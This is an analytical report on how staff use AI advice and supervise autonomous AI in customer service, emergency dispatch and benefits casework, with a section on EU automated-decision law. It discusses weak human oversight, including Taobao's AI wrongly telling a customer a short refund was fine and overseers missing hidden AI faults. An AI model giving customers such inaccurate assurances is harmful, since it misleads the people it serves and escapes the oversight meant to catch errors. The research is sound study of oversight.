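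### Caseworkers with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments of this kind use lay people. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues instead tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). They help people apply for food stamps, the US programme that pays for poor households' groceries. Like service agents, the caseworkers explain rules they didn't make. They cover a dozen or more benefit programmes, so they can hardly know each one in detail.

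Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme. In one, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income. The rules allow this only for clients who are 60 or older or legally disabled. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government reviewers find in real cases, and at least two specialists confirmed each answer.

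The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a suggestion with every question. They set the share of right suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%. The suggestions came from two of OpenAI's language models. Specialists helped choose the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one, so the wrong suggestions were harder to spot than an average error. The text appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up.

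Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Even a poor chatbot (53–73% right) raised this to 57% on average, while a medium one (80–93%) raised it to 73% and a very good one (96–100%) raised it to 76%.

To separate the effects of right and wrong suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong one. The last column below shows the share of suggestions that would have to be right for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it, calculated by applying the formula from the invented example to the study's results.

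| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Share right needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

When a chatbot suggested wrong answers, caseworkers gave about half as many right answers as they would have without it. This drop was largest on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. Right suggestions helped most on hard questions, where caseworkers knew little themselves.

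On easy questions, a chatbot would have to be right about four times in five to do no harm on average. The chatbot that the developer Nava built for these caseworkers is close to that level. It answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when it had to write a free answer. It probably makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so it may still help a little there. Experts find most questions easy, which could be one reason the software company's best agents gained almost nothing from their tool.

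The results for easy and hard questions are less reliable than those in the bottom row. Only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also sorted the questions after the experiment, by how well the caseworkers without suggestions had done, and used those same caseworkers as the comparison. Some questions will have ended up in the easy group because a few people guessed well. The caseworkers without suggestions therefore look better than they really were on easy questions and worse on hard ones, just as luck distorted the ranking of agents at Taobao. This exaggerates both the harm from wrong suggestions on easy questions and the benefit of right ones on hard questions.

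### Caseworkers could not judge the chatbot's quality

After the test, the researchers asked caseworkers how accurate they thought the chatbot had been. Their estimates were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Caseworkers said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions. This share did not differ significantly between poor and excellent chatbots or change much over the 45 questions. Some people tended to agree with the chatbot and others did not, largely regardless of how good it was.

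Caseworkers had four years of experience on average, but their years in the job were only weakly associated with their results. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Nava's own account of the research, Chen, Esposito and colleagues claim that such tools improve accuracy "particularly for newer staff", but the published analysis of the experiment gives little support for this.

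Caseworkers who believed the chatbot was accurate did better than those who doubted it. They may have done so without being better judges of its suggestions, because almost every chatbot in the experiment was right more often than an unaided caseworker, so anyone who followed more suggestions would usually score higher. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which tested how people use a chatbot to find information, found that participants with more trust in chatbots did better when the first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. If an employer simply urges agents to trust the tool, the agents may therefore reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones.

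### Right suggestions that caseworkers did not use

Caseworkers scored 76% with chatbots that were 96–100% accurate, although they could have scored close to 100% by following every suggestion. On hard questions, they scored only 65% with a chatbot that was always right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than the harm from wrong suggestions.

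Their results support this if every wrong answer counts the same. If caseworkers answered 100 questions like the 35 in the table with a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, they would give about 23 wrong answers despite seeing a right suggestion. Wrong suggestions would lead them to give about three more wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. But most of the clients given those 23 answers would have received a wrong answer without the chatbot too. The three clients given wrong answers because of the chatbot are worse off for its use, and they may have more reason to complain.

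Gosciak and colleagues suspect that caseworkers did not trust the chatbot enough. Research on fact-checking by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) points to a different cause. Participants gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they underrated the AI.

The results on the hard questions fit that explanation. Caseworkers without suggestions got 22% of them right, about what they would get by guessing among four or five possible answers (20–25%). When shown a correct suggestion, they still chose a different answer about a third of the time. People who knew they were guessing would have little reason to reject a suggestion, so many caseworkers were probably sure of a rule they had misremembered. This is only a clue, because the way the researchers sorted the questions makes unaided caseworkers look somewhat worse than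 they were.

Caseworkers spent about as long on questions with a suggestion (a median of 37 seconds) as on those without one (38 seconds). Slightly fewer reported high mental effort with suggestions (56% compared with 61%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. There is no sign in these results that the chatbot made caseworkers careless, though 37% of all participants failed a question testing whether they were reading attentively. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main results because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention at work.

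During the test, no client was waiting and every question came with a suggestion, whereas in ordinary work caseworkers had to ask for one. Chen and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations. About 65% of those who had access used it, and they sent an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. A chatbot that raises accuracy by 20 points on the questions it answers can have very little effect on a caseworker's results if she uses it once a week.

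### What the agent knows and the software does not

The caseworkers and their chatbot had the same facts about each client, but a service agent often has information that the software lacks. For example, a colleague may have just told her that a warehouse is closed. She should rely on the tool less than usual only in cases where that information matters.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend not to make this distinction. They take an average of their own estimate and the algorithm's, and give each the same weight every time:

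final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

Suppose an agent tells two customers when their parcels will arrive. Both times she expects six days and the software predicts two. She gives the estimates equal weight (w = 0.5, where w is the weight on her own estimate), so she promises four days. For the first customer, she expects six days because she knows the warehouse is closed. She is right, so her promise is two days too short. For the second, she has only a vague feeling that deliveries are slow, and the software's estimate turns out to be correct, so her promise is two days too long. She should have relied entirely on her own estimate for the first customer (w = 1) and on the software's for the second (w = 0).

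*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments in which participants predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They followed the algorithm too much when they had valuable information of their own and too little when they did not. Telling them which facts the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could then work out whether it had already used their information.

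An agent cannot average two replies when, for example, she must either offer a refund or refuse it. The closest she could come to giving advice a constant weight would be to follow the same share of suggestions whatever she knows about the case, much as the caseworkers followed about 70% whatever the chatbot's quality. Experienced agents may have more private knowledge, but they benefit from it only if they can tell when the software lacks it.

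People can also make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how a person combines AI advice with what they already know. The benefit depends partly on how much the advice adds to that knowledge. The paper's title also includes the term "correlation neglect", which means failing to notice that two opinions rest on the same evidence.

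In an invented example, an agent has read a help article and thinks there is a 70% chance that the customer is entitled to a refund. The tool also gives 70%, based on the same article. If she treats the tool as a second, independent source, she multiplies the odds (7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4) and becomes 84% sure. But the tool's estimate adds no new evidence, so she should still be 70% sure. If the article is out of date, both estimates are wrong, and their agreement makes her less likely to check.

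People do catch bad advice under some conditions. In a field experiment in the same special issue, Wang and colleagues had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together. The pairs did better than either people or the algorithm alone in all four versions of the task. They gained most when the evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and used them as a reason to override it. An agent could have noticed a similar inconsistency between the refund draft and its source article, but only by opening the article.

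### Advice while customers are waiting

*Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment with a queue, which none of the experiments so far had. The researchers tested whether the pressure of a queue makes people follow an algorithm more often, and whether they then work faster. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. The researchers also interviewed staff at ReUp Education, a company whose coaches use algorithms in their work with students.

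Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, they saw how that person had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, then chose one of eight others to recommend. They served one customer at a time while the rest waited in a visible line. Each session had five rounds of five minutes. Pay depended on how much the customer liked the joke and how long the customer had been there, including time in line.

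Some participants had a good algorithm, some had a poor one and some had none. Customers arrived either slowly or quickly, and in the quick version a new one came at random intervals averaging eight seconds. Participants saw the algorithm's choice only if they requested it by clicking a button. The same click selected it as their answer, so accepting it took almost no effort.

Both a good algorithm and a busy queue made participants more willing to use the advice. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the good one gave better recommendations and those with the poor one gave slightly worse ones. Bad advice also made the caseworkers do worse than they could alone. Snyder and colleagues varied the algorithm's overall quality, and their published results do not show whether participants could spot individual bad recommendations.

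In a survey at Taobao, most agents said they tend to follow suggestions when they are busy. The joke experiment is better evidence that a heavy workload causes this, because the researchers controlled the workload. If people also follow a poor algorithm more often under pressure, wrong suggestions will do the most harm during busy hours.

Participants worked faster with an algorithm only if it was good and the queue was busy. In the other versions of the experiment, they were no faster than participants without one, although they would have earned more by speeding up. Someone who forms her own opinion before asking for advice and then compares the two may make a better choice, but this adds a step. To save time, she has to accept the advice without much thought.

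A little arithmetic shows how much those extra seconds can cost. If an agent takes exactly S seconds per customer and customers arrive at random every T seconds on average, she is busy for a share u = S ÷ T of the time. In the long run, the average time from a customer's arrival to the answer is:

S + S × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

When a new customer arrives every eight seconds and an agent takes seven seconds to serve each one, customers spend about 32 seconds on average waiting and being served. If she takes only six seconds, they spend about 15. When a customer arrives every 16 seconds, the same improvement reduces the average only from about 10 seconds to 8. The five-minute rounds are too short for these averages to settle, but one second of hesitation adds far more delay when the line is long.

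Participants with a busy queue and the good algorithm became especially quick in later rounds, as they increasingly chose its advice by default. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of the research, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) reported that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm and that the effect of a busy queue grew over time. They suggested that more customers gave participants more chances to learn how well the algorithm worked.

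The conditions for learning were unusually good because the screen showed participants what they had earned from the last customer, according to the instructions published by Snyder and colleagues. But a service agent may never find out that the refund date she sent was wrong. The participants also had no special knowledge of jokes, so they lost little when they stopped thinking for themselves.

Staff who have useful knowledge may lose more by relying on AI advice. In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters either a better or a weaker AI to help them assess job applications. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications and assessed them less accurately than those with the weaker one, which he described as "falling asleep at the wheel".

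The caseworkers showed no such decline. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot's and then levelled off, and they spent as long on each question as people without suggestions. One possible reason is that recruiters had something to add to the AI's assessment, while caseworkers were close to guessing on many questions. The caseworker test may also have been too short for them to become complacent, since even those with the best chatbot used it for only 45 questions. Agents at the software company used their tool for months and followed its suggestions more and more often.

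### When emergency call-takers did not act on alerts

In a Copenhagen trial, software alerted emergency dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests but did not clearly improve their recognition of them. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues published the trial in 2021 as *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, who tell callers how to give chest compressions while an ambulance is on its way. The software analysed the call and updated its estimate of the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When that probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

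The software processed about 169,000 calls over 16 months, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest.

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly identified as something else | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software wrongly flagged 2.6% of the roughly 168,000 calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, which produced more than 4,000 false alarms. Because cardiac arrests are so rare, there were fewer than 1,000 correct alerts, so more than four in five alerts were false.

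Each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly assigned the call to show the dispatcher an alert or no alert. After excluding false alarms and calls such as those in which somebody had already started chest compressions, they had 654 real cases. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 with an alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without one (90.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest in both groups, and a similar share of callers received instructions for chest compressions (65% with an alert and 62% without).

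Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The recognition rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the trial compared only arrests that the software had already detected, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5. Recognition rates with and without alerts differed by 2.6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 points calculated from the published counts, so the alerts may have had no effect or may have helped dispatchers recognise most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

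Alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, and the gap was nearly the same when the software hid the alert. If dispatchers had acted on the alerts at once, they would have been about 20 seconds faster. The times have a margin of error of roughly 15 seconds, so a gain that large is unlikely to have occurred. Most dispatchers seem to have kept asking their own questions until they were convinced.

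Dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts, even though their response looks like under-reliance in these 654 cases, where the alerts were right. During a call, a dispatcher knows that most alerts turn out to be false, but not whether this one is. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 unnecessary emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. When they disagreed with an alert, they were right about 97% of the time.

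Following the alerts could still have been the better policy. The extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, and a patient can die if a cardiac arrest is missed. Whether the extra responses are worthwhile depends on who else would have to wait for an ambulance. A dispatcher may therefore have good reason to follow an alert that is probably false. At a bank, a mistaken promise about a customer's money can be expensive, so an agent may have good reason to check a suggestion even when it is probably right. Staff who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot rely on it appropriately, and can at best weigh the harm of following wrong advice against the harm of ignoring right advice.

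The dispatchers had little to help them judge whether an alert was right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool did not explain how it reached its predictions. If the caller's description of the patient's breathing had triggered an alert, for instance, the dispatcher could not see this and so would not know to ask about it. Blomberg and colleagues also regret not training dispatchers more in how to use the alerts.

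Staff may have paid too little attention to some alerts. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a banking app that warned customers when their account was about to run out of money. Many did nothing, although they had no reason to distrust the warning. More of them responded when the messages were simpler. In Copenhagen, staff had to notice the alert while listening to a caller who might be describing a dying relative.

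People who ignore advice can also struggle to learn that they should have followed it. The same introduction summarises a theoretical paper by de Véricourt and Gurkan on experts who can override a machine. If an expert learns the outcome only when she makes certain decisions, she may remain unsure for years whether the machine is better than she is.

The study may have underestimated the benefit of the alerts because dispatchers could have learned from them. The same people took calls with and without alerts, so a dispatcher who noticed which calls triggered an alert might have later recognised similar calls without one. That would have improved the results without alerts and made the difference look smaller.

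*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a later review, estimates that dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests in the first call and describes clear potential for software to help. It supports this with an analysis of 108,607 past emergency calls from Copenhagen. Such an analysis can show what the software detects, but not whether dispatchers will act on its alerts during live calls.

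## When the agent supervises an AI that answers customers itself

The suggestions described so far reached customers only when an agent sent or said them. In August 2024, Taobao tested an AI system that answered some customers itself while agents watched and could take over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analyse the test in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Chats with the AI were shorter, but customers gave them clearly lower ratings, and customers who had become angry with the AI were still dissatisfied after an agent took over. Agents gave slightly better service than before to the customers they served without the AI.

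### The AI acts and the agent may object

The test ran from 15 to 31 August and included 647 agents. Taobao chose 302 of them at random to supervise the AI in standard cases and serve all other customers themselves. The other 345 served all their customers themselves. The data contain 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the test. Software labelled 5.8% of the chats as suitable for the AI, and more than half of these concerned payments. It labelled chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat with and without the AI.

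The AI works out the likely problem from the customer's order and earlier chats, asks questions, and then follows a standard procedure with fixed actions and reply templates. In one example, a customer paid 653 but received a refund of 598. The AI first guessed the question was about a closed transaction. After the customer sent a screenshot, it replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The agent who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the money.

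Two programs monitor these chats. One raises a technical alarm when the AI can't handle the customer's request. The other raises an alarm, called an anger alarm here, when the customer's words suggest frustration or doubt about the service. Either alarm passes the chat to the agent. She can also take over at any time without an alarm, and once she does, she finishes the chat herself.

While an agent spends two minutes with another customer, an AI that answers by itself may give the first customer two wrong answers. If the software only drafted replies, the agent's inattention would delay the reply rather than let errors through.

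Over-reliance also becomes harder to detect. The log shows when an agent sent a wrong draft, but if she left the chat to the AI, it doesn't show whether she read the messages and agreed with them or never looked. It is hard to watch chats closely all day while doing other work. In a survey of people who work with software, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 40.2% let AI systems run with little active monitoring. Taobao's agents had about three chats open at a time, including those they supervised.

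### Shorter chats and lower ratings

Before any adjustments, the average chat in the data lasted 462 seconds and was rated 3.57 out of 5. In 43% of cases, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days. The table shows how these measures changed for agents who supervised the AI, compared with agents who did not.

| Type of chat | Chat length | Customer rating | Repeat contact within seven days |
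|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI (5.8%) | −15% | −0.41 | +2.3 points* |
| All others (94.2%) | −2% | +0.09 | +0.2 points* |
| All chats | −3% | +0.06* | +0.3 points* |

\* too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers give 16.8% for the reduction in length in the top row, because they again read a logarithmic result directly as a percentage.

In the chats it handled, the AI may have left somewhat more problems unsolved than agents would have. The estimated increase in repeat contacts is 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so they could have risen by as much as 5 points. When the researchers average results by hour instead of by day, the increase is 2.5 points and statistically significant. Their conclusion that the AI had little effect on whether customers' problems were solved is too reassuring for these chats.

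Per 1,000 chats, about 58 customers gave ratings 0.41 points lower and 942 gave ratings 0.09 points higher, so the total gain was larger than the total loss. But the losses fell on the customers whom the software had assigned to the AI, and their ratings fell by more than the other customers' ratings rose.

### Takeovers after an alarm and by choice

To see when agents could rescue a chat, the researchers grouped the AI's chats by how they continued. They paired each one with a chat that an agent without the AI had handled from the start, which produced 11,069 pairs. The chats in each pair matched on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the agent's past performance.

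| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Chat length | Customer rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a technical alarm | 44% | +21% | −0.01* | +0.4 points* |
| Takeover after an anger alarm | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Takeover by the agent's own decision | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points* |
| No takeover | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 points* |

\* not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

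The same correction matters most in the bottom row, where it changes the reported reduction in chat length from 64.6% to about 48%.

After a technical alarm, customers were as satisfied as those who had an agent from the start, and they contacted support again about as often. Their chats were about 20% longer because the AI had first tried and failed to help. After an anger alarm, chats were about 50% longer, ratings fell by almost a point and more customers had to write again. Ratings fell by less when agents themselves decided to step in. The researchers also see an improvement in repeat contacts in these cases, but it is significant only at the weaker 10% level.

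Agents took over from the AI in 65% of the chats it had started. Since few chats were suitable for the AI in the first place, it finished only about 2% of all these agents' chats on its own.

Chats in which nobody took over also account for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, calculated by multiplying each group's change by its share of chats. Those with an anger alarm account for less than a fifth. The researchers suspect that customers disliked the AI's style, because the share who came back did not change. Some customers may also have given up, which would look like a chat that the AI had resolved. In either case, improving how agents step in after alarms would not address most of the dissatisfaction.

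People can also overlook faults when watching is their only task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI systems that carried out work for them. They ran tests and looked at the results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. The number of faults they found varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. Taobao's agents had even less evidence to work with if a customer was unhappy without saying so and no alarm appeared.

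### What agents did after they took over

The researchers attribute the poor results after anger alarms partly to a lack of effort by the agents. They counted the agents' messages and had Alibaba's language model Qwen score the content.

| After the takeover | Technical alarm | Anger alarm | Agent's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the agent | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 s | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |
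| Agent's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the agent was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

"Proactive" means, for example, that the agent explained something or followed it up without being asked. After anger alarms, agents also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. The researchers compare this with learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after learning that their actions make no difference. An agent who expects an angry customer to give one star no matter what may decide to save her energy for other customers.

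The difference in effort is smaller than the researchers' description suggests. Agents sent about 10% fewer messages, and any difference between their reply speed and that of agents who took over after a technical alarm could be due to chance. Their share of the exchanges was low mostly because the AI had been talking to the customer for longer before they took over. Agents had about five exchanges with the customer in all three groups. If those five made up 43% of the chat, the AI had already had about seven, compared with three or four in the other groups.

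The drop in proactive behaviour is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't necessarily mean that agents had given up. After seven exchanges with the AI, the customer may already have supplied the order number and the screenshot, leaving the agent less to ask. The scoring may also contribute to the difference, because the researchers told Qwen to give low scores when a chat contained little evidence, so agents who wrote fewer messages would tend to score lower. Empathy did not fall, though it might have if agents had stopped trying.

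The researchers think some takeovers work mainly because they happen early. Anger alarms came late in the chat, when the customer's mood was already bad, while technical alarms and agents' own decisions to take over came much earlier. After these early takeovers, agents put in a similar amount of effort whether or not an alarm had prompted them. The researchers therefore infer that agents did well on their own initiative mainly because they stepped in sooner.

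### Angry customers may have had harder problems

Taobao randomly assigned agents to supervise the AI, but the alarms did not occur at random. An anger alarm goes off when a chat is going badly, and some of these chats would have gone badly with an agent as well.

In a hypothetical group of 100 customers, ten have a problem that nobody can solve. These ten become angry and give a rating of 1 whoever answers them, and the other 90 give a 4, so the average is 3.7. The AI in this example does exactly as well as human agents. Its anger alarm flags the ten angry customers, and the researchers compare them with customers of human agents whose chats began in a similar way. The flagged customers average 1 and the comparison customers average 3.7, so the AI appears to lower ratings by 2.7 points although it has harmed nobody.

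Matching on the first message helps only if that message shows how hard the problem is. The customer with the missing refund began with "Hello". The first messages in the chats with anger alarms were almost as calm as those in the comparison chats, at 1.73 and 1.67 on a scale where 5 is the most negative. The trouble started later, and it is unknown how many of the comparison chats also got worse. A loss of 0.93 points could therefore come from harder problems alone.

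The same sorting makes chats without a takeover look better than they should. In the invented example, the remaining 90 customers gave a 4, 0.3 points above the comparison group. Ratings for Taobao's AI were 0.86 points lower even in chats that had raised no alarm, so its true effect on those customers was probably worse. When agents themselves decided whether to step in, the direction of the error is unclear, because they may have taken over chats that looked difficult or chats they thought they could still save.

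The results for the four groups, weighted by their shares, imply that repeat contacts rose by about 0.1 points, while the randomised comparison shows a rise of 2.3 points. This gap could be due to chance, but it is another reason to trust the overall results more than the results by type of takeover.

Pay could be another reason for weak effort. If ratings in the AI's chats do not affect an agent's pay, she earns nothing extra for spending ten minutes winning back an angry customer. But the same would be true after technical alarms, so pay alone could not explain why agents were more proactive there. It could still matter most when a good result takes the most work. A company that rewards agents for winning back angry customers might see better results. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told the Tuck School of Business that agents who deal with angry customers all the time should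 have extra training, incentives and recognition.

Taobao could test how much timing matters by making the anger alarm more sensitive in a random half of the AI's chats. It would need to compare all the chats in each half, including those without an alarm, to avoid selecting the angry customers again. A more sensitive alarm would also interrupt agents more often for customers who were never going to complain, and the test would show whether stepping in earlier is worth the extra interruptions.

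Debt collection provides some evidence that people who take over from an AI cannot fully make up for its weaker start. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, partly with a randomised experiment. AI callers were much less effective than people. Replacing them with people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. The comparison was not limited to borrowers who had become angry. Collecting debt is also a different task from helping customers, and six days is much longer than a Taobao chat.

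### More attention for everybody else

Agents who supervised the AI switched away from their other chats slightly less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from each one, out of an average of about 213 seconds. The researchers believe this is why the customers in those chats gave better ratings. They suspect the opposite happened with the earlier suggestion tool, when the best agents seemed to leave customers waiting longer.

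The number of chats agents had open at once did not change, nor did the way Taobao distributed them. When the AI handles one of an agent's three open chats, the agent has less to do in that chat and can focus on the other two.

It is less obvious how so few AI chats could have helped so many customers. If an agent has three chats open at a time, each chat overlaps with roughly four others over its whole length. Since 5.8% of chats were suitable for the AI, only about 21% of the other chats overlapped with one of these. If the whole gain came from that 21%, their ratings must have risen by more than 0.4 points (0.09 ÷ 0.21), which is a lot to gain from an agent being slightly less distracted.

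Agents may instead have shifted effort to other customers throughout the day, especially if only ratings from those chats counted towards their pay. Or the true gain may be smaller than the estimate, which falls to 0.06 points when the researchers average by hour but remains statistically significant.

The gain matters when a company decides whether agents should only supervise the AI or also serve customers themselves. Agents who only supervised would probably notice an annoyed customer sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already failed to help, and they might slowly forget how to solve ordinary problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues similarly that supervising AI systems in general weakens the abilities people need to supervise well. Agents who do both jobs keep in practice and may serve other customers better, but they are more likely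 to be busy when an AI chat goes wrong. Taobao tested only the mixed role, so its data cannot show which arrangement works better.

### Other companies that let the AI answer

Language models have improved a great deal since August 2024, and newer systems may do better. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe five autonomous AI systems at their own employer, the bank Nubank. The systems transfer a customer to a human agent when the request falls outside their procedures, when they cannot retrieve the data they need, or when their confidence in an answer is low. Later versions of the system that answers card-delivery questions also detect when customers are frustrated and transfer them early.

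Nubank measures satisfaction by asking customers right after a contact whether they would recommend the service, then subtracting the share of critics from the share of supporters. Four of the five systems scored 1 to 10 points below expert human agents. The fifth, for customers with overdue debts, scored almost 24 points below. The card delivery system scored 37 points higher than its first version, but that version could only look up articles and transfer customers. Over ten later versions, Nubank added frustration detection and many other functions, such as reissuing a card, so the figures do not show how much the early transfers helped.

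The comparison with human agents is also skewed if the AI passes its difficult customers to them, because those customers then count towards the human agents' score and not the AI's. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise satisfaction by sending frustrated customers directly to people, though it then automates fewer contacts. The real gap may therefore be wider than 1 to 10 points.

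A transfer also helps less if the customer has to start again. PYMNTS's *Best Buy Uses AI to Stop Passing Customers Around* reports that 96% of contact-centre managers believe the agent receives what the customer has told the AI, while 83% of consumers say they still have to repeat themselves. According to the same article, the American electronics retailer Best Buy raised the share of calls it resolves without a human by more than 50%, but that figure does not show how customers fared when the AI failed.

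Customers mostly accept an AI as long as they can still reach a person. IT-Online's *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,566 customers by the research company Gartner. Half said that AI makes it easier to contact companies, and 87% considered the option of reaching a person essential. A button for reaching a person would let customers ask for help before they are angry enough to set off an alarm. It could also help some of the unhappy customers at Taobao who never set one off.

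Some companies have cut staff because they expect AI to do the work. Klarna, a payment company, replaced most of its service representatives with AI in 2024 and later brought people back because the AI struggled with complex problems, according to the Tuck School of Business. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service managers and found that 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI by early 2027, while 85% were giving their agents more responsibilities. At Taobao, agents had to finish about two-thirds of the chats that the AI began, which they could do only because they were already at work and knew the job.

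## When the law says a human has really decided

Under EU data protection law, customers have extra rights when software alone makes a serious decision about them. A company might seem to avoid these rules by having an agent pass on the software's answer, so courts and regulators have had to consider how much the agent must contribute to the decision. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some workplace systems and bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions from their voices or faces.

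### A credit score that counted as the decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

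The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

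The court held that SCHUFA's score could meet all three conditions, although SCHUFA never refused anybody a loan. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and a computer had produced the score. As for its effect, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the score is the automated decision.

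The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the customer couldn't get the explanation she had a right to, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it.

The CJEU's press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the test as whether clients give the score a "determining role". The court left the German judges to decide whether a national law on credit scoring provides a valid exception. It also didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Following the score in "almost all cases" was enough, but a bank that still lent to half of its low-scoring applicants would be harder to judge.

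### A refused refund and a refused payment plan

Suppose a customer of an electricity company has fallen behind on her bills and asks to pay in instalments. Software estimates how likely she is to keep up the payments and advises the agent to refuse, and the agent refuses. If the estimate comes from an outside credit agency and agents nearly always follow it, this closely resembles the SCHUFA case.

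If the electricity company produces the estimate itself, the gap that worried the court is smaller, because the same company holds the data and makes the refusal. A court might still treat the estimate as the decision, since the broad meaning of the word does not depend on a second company. The customer could also argue more simply that the agent only passed on the result, so the refusal was automated. The company would then need one of the three exceptions. It could hardly claim that automation was necessary for the contract when it already employed people who could decide.

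The company would also have to explain the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a later case, from February 2025, the CJEU held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. An agent whose screen shows only "refuse" cannot give the customer that explanation.

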